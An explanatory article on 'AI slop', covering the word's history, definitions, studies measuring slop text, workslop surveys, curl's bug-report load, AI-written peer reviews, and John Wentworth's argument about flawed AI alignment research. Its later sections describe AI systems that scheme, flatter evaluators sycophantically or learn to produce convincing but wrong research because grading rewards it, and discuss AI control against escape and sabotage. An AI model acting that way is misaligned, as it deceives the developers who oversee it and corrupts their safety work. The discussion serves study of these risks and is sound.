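# AI slop, from junk content to flawed alignment research

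## Where the word "slop" came from and what it means

"Slop" is an informal, usually scornful word for low-quality material made with artificial intelligence (AI), often in bulk. It became common in 2024 as a word for junk pictures, articles and videos online, and people soon used it for office documents, bug reports and scientific papers too. Some researchers also use it for stock phrases in AI-written text. In January 2025 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend), used the word in a more serious sense, for AI-written alignment research that looks right but is wrong and that people accept.

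Most written slop comes from language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. This process has no separate step for checking whether a sentence is true. Models learn a lot of true information in training, and many products add search or other checks, but a page of fluent text costs almost nothing to make, and its fluency is weak evidence that anyone has read it.

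### From pig feed to AI output

According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" first meant "soft mud" in the 1700s. By the 1800s it meant food scraps like those fed to pigs, and later rubbish of any sort.

*Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, collects early examples of "slop" in the AI sense. The oldest is from Rolling Stone of 27 January 2024. The journalist Robert Evans had attended a panel on deepfakes and "synthetic information", and told readers in brackets that "synthetic information" was the fancy term for AI-generated slop. He did not explain "slop". On 6 May 2024 @deepfates, a user of the social network X, wrote of watching the word become a term of art "in real time", and predicted that it would enter the dictionary as the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Both wrote as if the word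 was already in use. The Economist, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Slop* (2025), dates this sense to the early years of generative AI (AI that makes text, images, sound or video).

Two days after the @deepfates post, the software developer Simon Willison quoted it in full on a widely read blog, in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). Willison popularised the word but did not coin it. The blog post added the argument that sharing unreviewed AI output with other people is rude and that the habit needed a name. Later that month, Willison told the Guardian that before people had the word "spam", not everyone saw that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour. Willison hoped the word "slop" would help people see that publishing unchecked AI output is bad behaviour too.

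### Four definitions and three hard cases

Under Willison's definition, material is slop if someone generates it mindlessly, without reviewing it, and thrusts it on people who did not ask for it. Both conditions concern the publisher's conduct. The example in the post is an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see sight. Willison explicitly says that plenty of AI-generated content is not slop, just as plenty of promotional content is not spam.

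Ryan Broderick, who writes the newsletter Garbage Day, offered a wider definition, which Willison reposted on 10 July 2024. Broderick described slop as something that feels worthless to the viewer, feels forced on them by a corporation or an algorithm and, most crucially, feels optimised to be both. This definition describes the audience's experience and doesn't require AI. Broderick counted Taylor Swift's many alternate versions of songs and the marketing of the film *Deadpool & Wolverine* as slop, but not Kendrick Lamar's very long promotion of "Not Like Us". According to Pixel Envy's *‘Slop’ and ‘Content’*, Willison deliberately kept the word for AI products, while Broderick seemed to want a definition that reflected how people had begun to apply it to other things.

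A third sense comes from software security. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Daniel Stenberg (2025), founder of the free data-transfer program curl, complained of AI slop among the vulnerability reports that outsiders send to the project. The typical bad report, as described in RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, looks real but is not, and often includes a function call that the AI made up. Stenberg calls such reports slop because they are wrong or misleading, and does not apply the word to every report made with AI. By May 2026, Stenberg was describing a shift away from an "AI slop tsunami", although reports kept arriving in large numbers and people were still finding real flaws (Willison, 2026).

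People also use "slop" loosely to mean anything an AI makes. O'Toole's list already includes an example from 13 May 2024, when the writer Cory Doctorow said that bosses expect to be able to sell "whatever slop the AI makes". An essay in Scientific American objects to this use. It argues that many works people make with AI under close human guidance are original and affecting, and that some have hung in museums. If the word covers these works too, it no longer helps people pick out what deserves attention.

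Three cases separate these definitions.

| Definition of slop | A carefully reviewed AI-assisted essay | A correct but wordy AI bug report | Junk written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested and unreviewed AI output | No | Depends on whether the sender checked it | No |
| Worthless, forced on people, optimised to be so | No | No | Yes, if somebody pushes it at scale |
| Wrong or misleading | No, unless errors got past the review | No | Only if it is false, and only if AI is not required |
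| Anything AI made | Yes | Yes | No |

The essay counts as slop only in the loose sense of the word. Willison is happy to use language models for all sorts of work as long as a person reads the result and puts their name and reputation behind it.

The bug report is harder to classify. Suppose someone points an AI tool at curl, receives four pages about a flaw that happens to be real, and forwards them unread. By Stenberg's test, this is a good report with too many words, and by Broderick's it is far from worthless. It meets one of Willison's two conditions, because the sender reviewed nothing, but arguably not the other, because a project that invites vulnerability reports has in some sense asked for one. A maintainer also can't tell from the text whether the sender reviewed it, so one of two identical reports could be slop and the other not.

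Broderick's definition is nearly the only one that includes junk made by people. A content farm that pays people to write filler for search engines fits it well but falls outside Willison's definition and the loose one. Stenberg's criterion could in principle cover a false report that somebody wrote without AI, but complaints about slop at curl have always been about AI.

Slop can be defined as AI output of little value that someone passes on to others without proper review. This builds on Willison's definition by adding a requirement about quality, and it sensibly excludes all three cases. The essay was reviewed, the bug report is useful even if its sender was careless, and junk made by people is a real nuisance but already has older names.

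### Words of the year, and how much of it there is

By the end of 2025 the word had reached the dictionaries, as @deepfates had predicted. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year and defined it as low-quality digital content, usually mass-produced with AI. Its examples include fake news, junk books, office reports that waste colleagues' time, and videos of talking cats. Merriam-Webster also remarked that people found slop annoying and "ate it up", which fits poorly with Broderick's first condition, since people who enjoy the cat videos presumably get something out of them. The Economist chose "slop" too. In the passage on Language Log, it attributes its choice to OpenAI's release of Sora, a tool that makes videos from written prompts, after which such clips filled social media feeds.

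*Word of the Year for 2025* (2025) records that both the committee and the voting public at Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop". The dictionary defines it as low-quality content that often contains errors and that the user did not request. On 9 January 2026, the American Dialect Society chose "slop". More than three hundred people took part in the deliberations and the vote, according to *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026). *ADS 2025 Word of the Year (WOTY)* (2026) gives the society's definition as "low-quality, high-quantity content, most typically produced by generative AI", with a further sense for anything of little value that comes in mass quantities. Compounds of "slop" include "friend slop" and "sloppunk". Oxford University Press chose "rage bait" instead, in *And the Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is…* (2025).

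Macquarie's definition keeps Willison's condition that nobody asked for the content. The American Dialect Society's says slop is typically, but not necessarily, made by AI, which is closer to Broderick's use of the word. Willison's main complaint was that nobody had reviewed the content, but none of the three published definitions mentions review. Two of them mention quantity instead.

The streaming service Deezer measures that quantity for music, using software that looks for traces AI music generators leave in sound files. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks draw only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across Deezer's whole catalogue. A stream is fraudulent when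 someone has manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties.

Deezer's figures do not quite show that listeners do not want AI music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) explains that the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which sharply limits how many people come across them. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 97% failed to tell AI songs from human ones in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. Detection error is probably not the problem. Deezer, which also sells its detection tool, says the tool misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. At present volumes, that would mean around 180 misses and fewer than ten false alarms a day. The larger problem is that Deezer counts tracks by origin, so its 90,000 AI tracks a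 day are slop only in the loose sense, and some unknown share of them are songs that somebody worked on and cared about. The fraud figure is closer to the stricter sense, because tracks made to be played by bots were never meant for listeners.

### Slop as a way of writing

Readers often say they recognise slop by its padding, repetition and inflated tone. These are features of style, and whether the underlying thinking is any good is a separate question.

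Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to find out what people are reacting to. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define slop and list its marks. They sorted the answers into codes, tried the codes out with five professional copy-editors, and arrived at seven codes under three themes:

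- **Information utility:** density (how much a text conveys for its length) and relevance (whether it keeps to the task).
- **Information quality:** factuality and bias.
- **Style quality:** structure, which covers repetition and formulaic sentence patterns; coherence; and tone, which takes in unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

Only the last theme is about style in the ordinary sense. Nine of the 19 experts named relevance, more than named any other mark. Factuality and repetition came next, with seven each.

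Three of the copy-editors then reviewed news articles and short answers to search queries. The news set mixed human-written articles with AI versions. For each text, the annotators first said whether it seemed like slop to them, then marked the passages at fault. They hardly agreed on the overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs of annotators. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa can understate agreement when one label is uncommon, and the annotators called only 36% of articles slop on average. But Gwet's AC1, a statistic that allows for this, still ranged only from 0.07 to 0.21.

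They agreed much more on which passages were bad. In news articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages one annotator marked overlapped with another's, regardless of the fault each had assigned. Agreement on the kind of fault, measured by AC1, was fairly strong for factuality (0.75) and bias (0.73) but weak for tone (0.24) and structure (0.15), so trained readers differ on some of the properties that people most readily call sloppy writing. Still, texts with more marked passages were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.63. The faults that mattered most depended on the purpose of the text. Wrong facts and poor structure drove the verdict on short answers, while tone, coherence and relevance mattered more in news.

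One plausible interpretation is that people see roughly the same faults but disagree about how bad text must be to count as "slop". If so, any estimate of the share of text that is slop depends heavily on who judges it.

Using AI models as judges did not help. Shaib and colleagues gave the annotators' guide to three models, GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The models labelled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, while the humans labelled about 35%, and the models agreed with the humans no more often than chance would predict. When the team asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it picked out articles containing a bad passage with a precision of 0.81. Random picks would have done as well, because the humans had marked such a passage in 82% of the articles. Newer models may be better judges.

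### Taking the phrases out

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) uses "slop" more narrowly, for phrases that language models repeat far more often than people do. This kind of slop is easier to measure, and the paper introduces software that finds and removes it in three stages.

The first is a count. The team had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts on the forum Reddit, and divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human text:

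ρ(p) = frequency of p in the model's text ÷ frequency of p in human text

For Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, the name "Elara" scored 85,513. The score is a ratio to human usage, so it is this high largely because humans rarely write the name. Three-word phrases are more informative. "Heart hammered ribs" (the count leaves out small words such as "against") scored 1,192. The sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y", which many readers treat as the signature of AI prose, was 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing. Only related models shared habits, so each model needs its own list of them.

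The second stage works while the model writes. The obvious remedy, forbidding certain tokens outright, does too much damage. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", a ban on its first token also removes every other word that begins with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The reduction follows a simple rule:

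new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s is a strength between 0 and 1. A low setting still allows a listed word where the text needs it. Suppose a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. At s = 0.2 its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about a twentieth of that. The sampler discards any candidate with less than a tenth of the top candidate's probability, so it discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry". At full strength the sampler removed every listed phrase, but repeatedly going back cut the rate of output by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000.

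To avoid that cost, the third stage trains the habit out of the model. Each time the sampler backtracks, it saves the text so far, the rejected token (say, "Elara") and several acceptable alternatives ("Nadia", "Freya"). Training on these records minimises a sum of three penalties:

L = L_pref + λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_nontarget

L_pref is high while the alternatives score less than a set margin above the rejected token, and it switches off once they reach that margin. L_target lets the scores of these tokens move freely within a small window and penalises larger shifts. L_nontarget keeps all other tokens close to their original scores. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two penalties count. Without the switch-off, suppression in one test rose to 98%, but the score for writing quality fell from about 68 out of 100 to below 20.

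With the safeguards in place, Gemma lost 92% of the phrases on a 2,000-item list and 83% on an 8,000-item list, and its writing score changed by no more than about a point. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, removed 80–82% on the same data but lowered the writing score by 5 to 13 points. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, was more fragile, so Paech and colleagues had to train only its final layer, which removed 66%. The writing scores are somewhat uncertain because they came from AI judges, including GPT-5, one of the models that did badly at recognising slop when Shaib and colleagues tested them. Paech and colleagues ask for a repeat with human raters.

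The training compares "Elara" with "Freya", and no term in the penalty depends on whether a sentence is accurate. Accuracy on tests barely changed. Gemma got about 41% of the questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many fields, both before training and after training had removed 83% of its listed phrases. Its score on school mathematics problems moved from 88.8% to 88.9%.

Conversely, a wordy, formulaic report may describe a real flaw. Style is at most a rough cue to how much care went into a text, and software that removes stock phrases weakens that cue, which is why Paech and colleagues list evasion of AI-text detectors among its possible harms. If a bug report cites a function that doesn't exist, removing the stock phrases leaves the error in place and gives the maintainer one less reason to be suspicious.

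## The cost of checking slop in offices, software security and science

A maintainer has to check the source code to find out whether a function named in a bug report exists, while the person who sent the report may have spent only a minute on it. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists this asymmetry of effort as a typical feature of AI slop, along with "superficial competence", which means that the output looks like something that takes expertise to make but has little substance.

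Before language models, a convincing report or paper took hours to write, which discouraged people from sending bad ones. Roughly, it pays to send something when

chance of success × reward > cost of making it

If the cost of making it falls from a day's work to a minute's, it can pay to send things that will almost certainly fail. The recipient's costs follow a different rule. For someone who has to check everything that comes in,

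checking cost per useful item = checking cost per item ÷ share of items that are useful

If the share of useful items falls from one in five to one in twenty, finding each useful one takes four times as much work, even though each item is no harder to check. The recipient can check less, but then some errors get through.

### Workslop in offices

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, named the office version of this problem "workslop". Workslop is AI-generated work content that looks finished but "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Their article appeared in Harvard Business Review in September 2025 and came from a collaboration between Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes as a leadership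 coaching platform.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, although the text gives the number as 1,004. Forty per cent believed they had received workslop in the past month. On average, respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. They said each incident took an hour and 51 minutes to deal with. BetterUp converts this time into a cost of $186 a month per employee, or "over $9 million" a year for an organisation of 10,000.

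Those last two figures are consistent only if most employees bear no cost. If all 10,000 lost $186 a month, the total would be $186 × 12 × 10,000, or about $22.3 million a year. A total of $9 million requires about 41% of staff to bear the cost, which is the share of respondents who could recall a specific instance of workslop, according to the follow-up article *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026). The $186 is therefore the monthly cost per affected employee, and the average across the whole workforce is about $76. In June 2026, the summary at the top of The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* gave the $9 million without any firm size.

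Even $9 million probably overstates the loss. BetterUp also reports that recipients spent about 20 minutes longer dealing with an incident than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, about an hour and a half of the recipient's time replaces work the sender skipped. That's unfair to the recipient, who may also be better paid, but the firm loses only the extra 20 minutes and whatever time the sender spent on the AI version.

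The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced what they received, and they estimated their own lost time from memory. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the question in full. It gave respondents fairly loose clues, such as work that was "overly long" or "sounded different than normal". Collins's main objection is that nobody asked what the same colleagues would have sent without AI. People also made bad slides before 2022, and others had to fix them. The survey didn't ask about good AI-assisted work either, so it cannot show whether AI raised or lowered productivity overall. BetterUp also sells a product that it says helps companies get more out of AI.

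The study's most convincing finding may be that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said this of half or more of it. Senders know whether they used AI, and they have little reason to exaggerate. In the 2026 article, Niederhoffer and colleagues blame management. They report that 41% of employees said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and that respondents who felt competent and in control of the tools were half as likely to produce workslop. This evidence is correlational and comes from the same survey, and one of the three authors is BetterUp's chief executive.

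Later surveys agree that the problem is common but not on how common.

- A press release from Founder Reports (2026) says that 45% of 2,078 US workers had fixed or redone a colleague's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI.
- Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), an Israeli news report, cites an international study in which about 66% had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output.
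- In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work downstream to them. One of them hated getting documents labelled as AI-generated with a request to verify them, and saw this as the sender subcontracting the job.

The questions differ so much that nobody should read these percentages as a trend.

Two other surveys partly address Collins's point about benefits, though they mostly concern people correcting their own AI output. Workday, a business software company, found that rework offsets about 37% of the time people save with AI, according to HR Dive, which would leave most of the saving intact. Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* covers a survey in which users reported saving about 11 hours a week and spending more than six on checking, fixing and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account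 for that work, the net gain is under five hours. Within the same firm, the average user could save time while the people who receive the worst output lose it.

### Vulnerability reports at curl

The time spent checking slop is easier to estimate for the curl project than for offices, because curl publishes its security reports, including the wrong ones, and Stenberg has written about them for years. Office workers rarely record how long they spend on a bad memo.

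A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a product. curl started one in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in February 2026. By July 2025 the project had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,100 each. At that price, a report with a 1% chance of success is worth about $11 to the sender, which is good pay for writing one prompt but far too little for a day's research.

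In May 2025 somebody reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function named in the report didn't exist, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg told the audience he had wasted far too much time on the report.

In the past, about one report in six turned out to be a real security flaw. By early July 2025 the share for that year was about 5%, and Stenberg later put it at one in 20 or 30. Recognisable AI slop was probably not the whole reason for the drop. Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop, and removing them would raise the share of real flaws only from 5% to about 6%. Much of the rest was what he called "human slop", which had the same effect on the team, and he often suspected that AI had a part in that too.

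Each report took three or four people half an hour, and sometimes as long as three hours. The low end is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 person-hours per report. That comes to 30 person-hours for each vulnerability found if one report in twenty describes a real flaw, or 10 if 15% do. The high end, four people for three hours each, gives 240 and 80 person-hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one difficult fake could use up all of a volunteer's curl time for the week.

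Stenberg tried milder defences first. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He considered charging a refundable fee for each report but thought it hostile for an open project. Curl eventually stopped paying for reports, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) gives 31 January 2026 as the bounty's last day.

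At the same time, curl moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. The team soon regretted the move because GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. Curl was receiving substantially fewer reports by then, and he did not know why.

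The reports came back in March and were much better. By late April the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024. The volume was about double that of 2025. At these rates, the checking time per real flaw had fallen by two-thirds, but the team was finding about six times as many flaws and spending twice as long on checking. When a report is right, somebody also has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory, which the 1.5 hours don't include. In May, more than one report was arriving a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

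The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and the posts before it describe the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The break did not reduce the backlog of flaws for long, and the October release fixed 24, one of them serious. That month, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring and that the harder problem was now a high volume of high-quality reports. From 26 October, curl asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them.

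Good reports still need checking, partly because AI tools tend to overrate what they find. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Forty-one of the 45 pointed to a real problem, so it would be unfair to call them slop, but several maintainers still needed days to sort through them all.

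It is hard to say what ended the slop, since several things changed within a few weeks. curl dropped its bounty in January, so people had less reason to gamble on a bad report. The move to GitHub may have put off people who had accounts and habits on HackerOne, but this can't explain much after March, when curl moved back and the slop did not return. AI tools also improved. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same rise in volume and quality, and people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. Those projects did not all drop a bounty in January, which suggests better tools were a large part of the reason. But the poll was informal and is mainly evidence that good reports increased. The end of the bounty may still explain why so many of curl's bad reports went away. Money was not the only motive for sending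 reports, though, since an audience member at Stenberg's talk described a 600% rise at a project that had never paid for any.

### Papers, peer reviews and references

Science relies on a similar arrangement, in which researchers submit papers and other researchers check them, mostly without pay. Many researchers also post their papers as preprints, before peer review, on servers where volunteer moderators check them only lightly.

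On 31 October 2025 the preprint server arXiv announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research and a position paper argues for a view. Neither needs a new experiment or proof, so a language model can produce a passable one quickly. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. It described the change as a stricter application of an existing policy, under which moderators had always accepted such papers at their discretion. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting new submitters qualify with a university email address alone. The October rule applies to these types of paper regardless of quality, so it also delays good surveys until they pass peer review.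 It leaves the checking to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also using AI.

Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection software, ran its detector on all of the roughly 75,800 peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. To estimate false alarms, Pangram also tested reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged only about one in a thousand of these as even lightly AI-edited. At that rate, 75,800 human reviews would produce about 76 false alarms, while 21% amounts to nearly 16,000 reviews. Detection error is unlikely to explain the result, unless human reviewers have started to write much more like language models since 2022. The detector's main weakness is that it judges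 only the wording. It can flag both a review that a model wrote up from the notes of someone who studied the paper for a day and a review from someone who never opened it, though only the second is slop.

Invented references are better evidence that nobody checked. GPTZero, another detection company, examined 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. In January 2026 it reported at least 100 invented references in just over 50 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Its software flags references that it cannot match to anything online, and a person then looks at each one, which matters because the software also flags some real but obscure works. An invented reference is also sometimes hard to tell from a badly garbled one. The conference's organisers replied, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and the share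 of papers affected is small. But looking up a title takes a minute, while rerunning an experiment can take weeks, so the count is a poor guide to how many errors that take longer to check got through.

Reviewers and editors have long used good writing as a rough first sign of a careful paper. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still works. They analysed about two million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and versions of them rewritten by a language model. Once authors appeared to start using language models, their output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on bioRxiv and SSRN. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance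 among papers with such signs.

The detector was run only on abstracts, misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and doesn't distinguish papers that AI polished from papers it wrote. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, and the data end in 2024, before much stronger models came out. Researchers who took up AI may have been about to publish more anyway. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if polished prose is as good a sign of quality as it used to be. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that language models lower barriers for non-native English speakers, whose good research used to look worse than it was. An editor who can no longer sort submissions by their prose has to read the methods, which is fairer to those authors but takes longer for every paper.

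## John Wentworth's argument that slop threatens AI alignment

In January 2025 John Wentworth posted *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. The post discusses research on how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, so that it reliably does what people intend. A curl maintainer who spends long enough on a bug report can find out whether the flaw is real, but people may have to rely on this alignment research before they can check it.

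Wentworth expects "early transformative AI" to come before superintelligence. It would be roughly human-level and could greatly speed up research. Its developers could get bad alignment research from it because it might be scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. It might also be sycophantic and tell them what they want to hear, or make mistakes that are hard to spot. The post criticised AI control, a research programme that, as *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* explains, tries to keep people safe even from AI that is scheming against them.

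Slop in Wentworth's sense looks right, so it gets past the developers even though they check it, unlike the slop in offices and at conferences, which got through mostly because somebody didn't check it.

### The five premises

The argument has five steps.

1. Most of the danger comes from superintelligence, not from early transformative AI.
2. AI companies will rely on early transformative AI to work out how to align superintelligence.
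3. This is a hard-to-verify task, meaning that people cannot reliably judge whether a result is right. On such tasks the AI's answers will tend to look right and be wrong, because training rewards what evaluators like.
4. Nobody can safely test an answer by building the superintelligence.
5. The companies will accept the answer anyway.

Wentworth concludes that the median path to disaster, roughly the most typical one, involves slop rather than scheming. In his scenario, a company's alignment team asks its new AI for a way to align superintelligence. The team has only worked on present-day systems, so it is poorly equipped to judge plans for much stronger ones. It approves a plan that doesn't work, the company lets AI build ever more capable AI, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

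In one variant, a sycophantic AI produces clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work, and the team believes them. In another, a researcher asks the AI, as a safeguard, to attack its own proposal or prove that it is sound. The AI will probably find an argument that convinces these particular researchers before it finds a real solution, because such an argument is much easier to find. The team might also correctly establish that the AI is not scheming, and then trust research that is wrong for other reasons.

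### Slop or scheming

According to Wentworth, many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2–20% because that is how likely they think early transformative AI is to scheme successfully. He considers that range sensible for scheming but thinks most of the danger comes later (premise 1).

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that the post described the limits of control reasonably but did not show that it deserves less than about 20% of safety research. He thinks stopping a scheming AI from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a large scale, would reduce the risk in a wide range of futures. He also thinks slop is probably much harder to fix if the AI is scheming.

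This reply is compatible with premise 1. A scheming AI could deliberately hand over flawed alignment research, and the disaster would still come from the superintelligence that people built with it. So premise 1 alone doesn't establish that slop matters more than scheming. Wentworth answers that early transformative AI is unlikely to scheme enough, or competently enough, for this to be the main problem. He argued that if slop and scheming both stayed at their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle. Eight months later he wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified the question that divided them but had not yet debated it.

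A commenter on the post put numbers on the two stages. Suppose early transformative AI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 10%, and superintelligence, if people get that far, with a probability of 99%. The chance of surviving both is

0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%

Suppose also that a billion dollars spent on control would halve the first risk, while a billion spent on alignment would cut the second from 99% to 98%. The chance of survival then becomes

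with control: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%

with alignment: 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%

Control adds 0.05 percentage points and alignment adds 0.9, 18 times as much. The commenter still thought both were worth billions, so did not accept the model as a case against control.

All of these inputs are invented. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of survival at either stage. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a 1% chance of survival but raises a 90% chance only to 95%, which produces the factor of 18. If both risks were 10%, the two investments would be worth the same. If the second risk were 99% but the money cut it only to 98.95%, control would be worth slightly more. In the model, control has no effect on the second risk. If less scheming led to better alignment research, as Shlegeris expects, and this lowered the second risk by just a tenth of a percentage point, the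 gain from control would nearly triple.

### A full solution or a trustworthy successor

Premise 2 fairly describes what companies intend. Automating safety research is many companies' main plan, according to *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why the plan is attractive. If AI works on making AI more capable while a few people do the alignment work at human speed, the people will probably run out of time.

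Some critics reply that early transformative AI doesn't have to align superintelligence itself. It only has to help build a successor that is at least as trustworthy as human researchers and can continue the work. Clymer similarly thinks it would be enough to have AIs that are about as good at research as people, "vaguely try to be helpful", and stay aligned as they improve.

Wentworth partly anticipates this in his post. With more than two stages, each generation of AI has to get the next one to solve the remaining problems, and people have to start the chain correctly. A sceptical commenter conceded that aiming for a trustworthy successor makes the plan much better, but was nervous about ever trusting an AI enough to stop monitoring it.

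The successor plan makes the first check easier, because people can test an AI of about human level with much less danger. They still have to decide whether the successor is trustworthy, and if they use AI to help them decide, slop can get into that assessment too. One of the people who proposed this goal also thinks scheming is perhaps the main reason the goal could be very hard to achieve, which again favours Shlegeris's view of what to work on.

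### Why the answers might be wrong

In the post, Wentworth mostly assumes that AI produces slop, but he explained why in a later comment. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that score well. When work is hard to check, the people or systems scoring it have predictable biases. Suppose graders give six out of ten to a sound but unfamiliar proposal, and eight to a flawed one that builds on an idea they already like. Training on those scores makes the model more likely to produce proposals like the second.

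One commenter thought that sycophancy, at least, should be easy to fix by asking the same question in many ways, each implying different opinions, and averaging the answers. This might well cancel out flattery of a particular person, but it would not remove a mistake that most experts share. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth pointed out that training can teach a model to repeat such a mistake, because graders reward it for agreeing with the experts.

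Another commenter asked whether solving old puzzles in physics or biology and making surprising predictions that came true would show that an AI could produce more than slop. Wentworth expected such an AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment, because tasks that people can check differ systematically from tasks that they can't, so skill may not carry over. He noted that AI was already at its most impressive in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. He also thought that strong AI would probably need another major change in methods, after which extrapolating from current systems would make much less sense.

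This reply is a reason not to trust the AI's alignment research on the basis of breakthroughs in other fields alone, but it doesn't show that the research would be bad. Some skills, such as noticing a gap in an argument, may carry over well, and experiments are needed to find out how far they do.

Wentworth also argues that an AI good enough to do alignment research would not necessarily detect when it was writing slop. A language model trained only to predict text might produce excellent research after one prompt and mediocre research after another, because the second prompt leads it to predict what a less competent author would write. Prediction doesn't require it to work out what a better author would have written. Later training would make it use more of its ability only if doing so earned a better score.

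### Byrnes and Demski on whether slop is just weak AI

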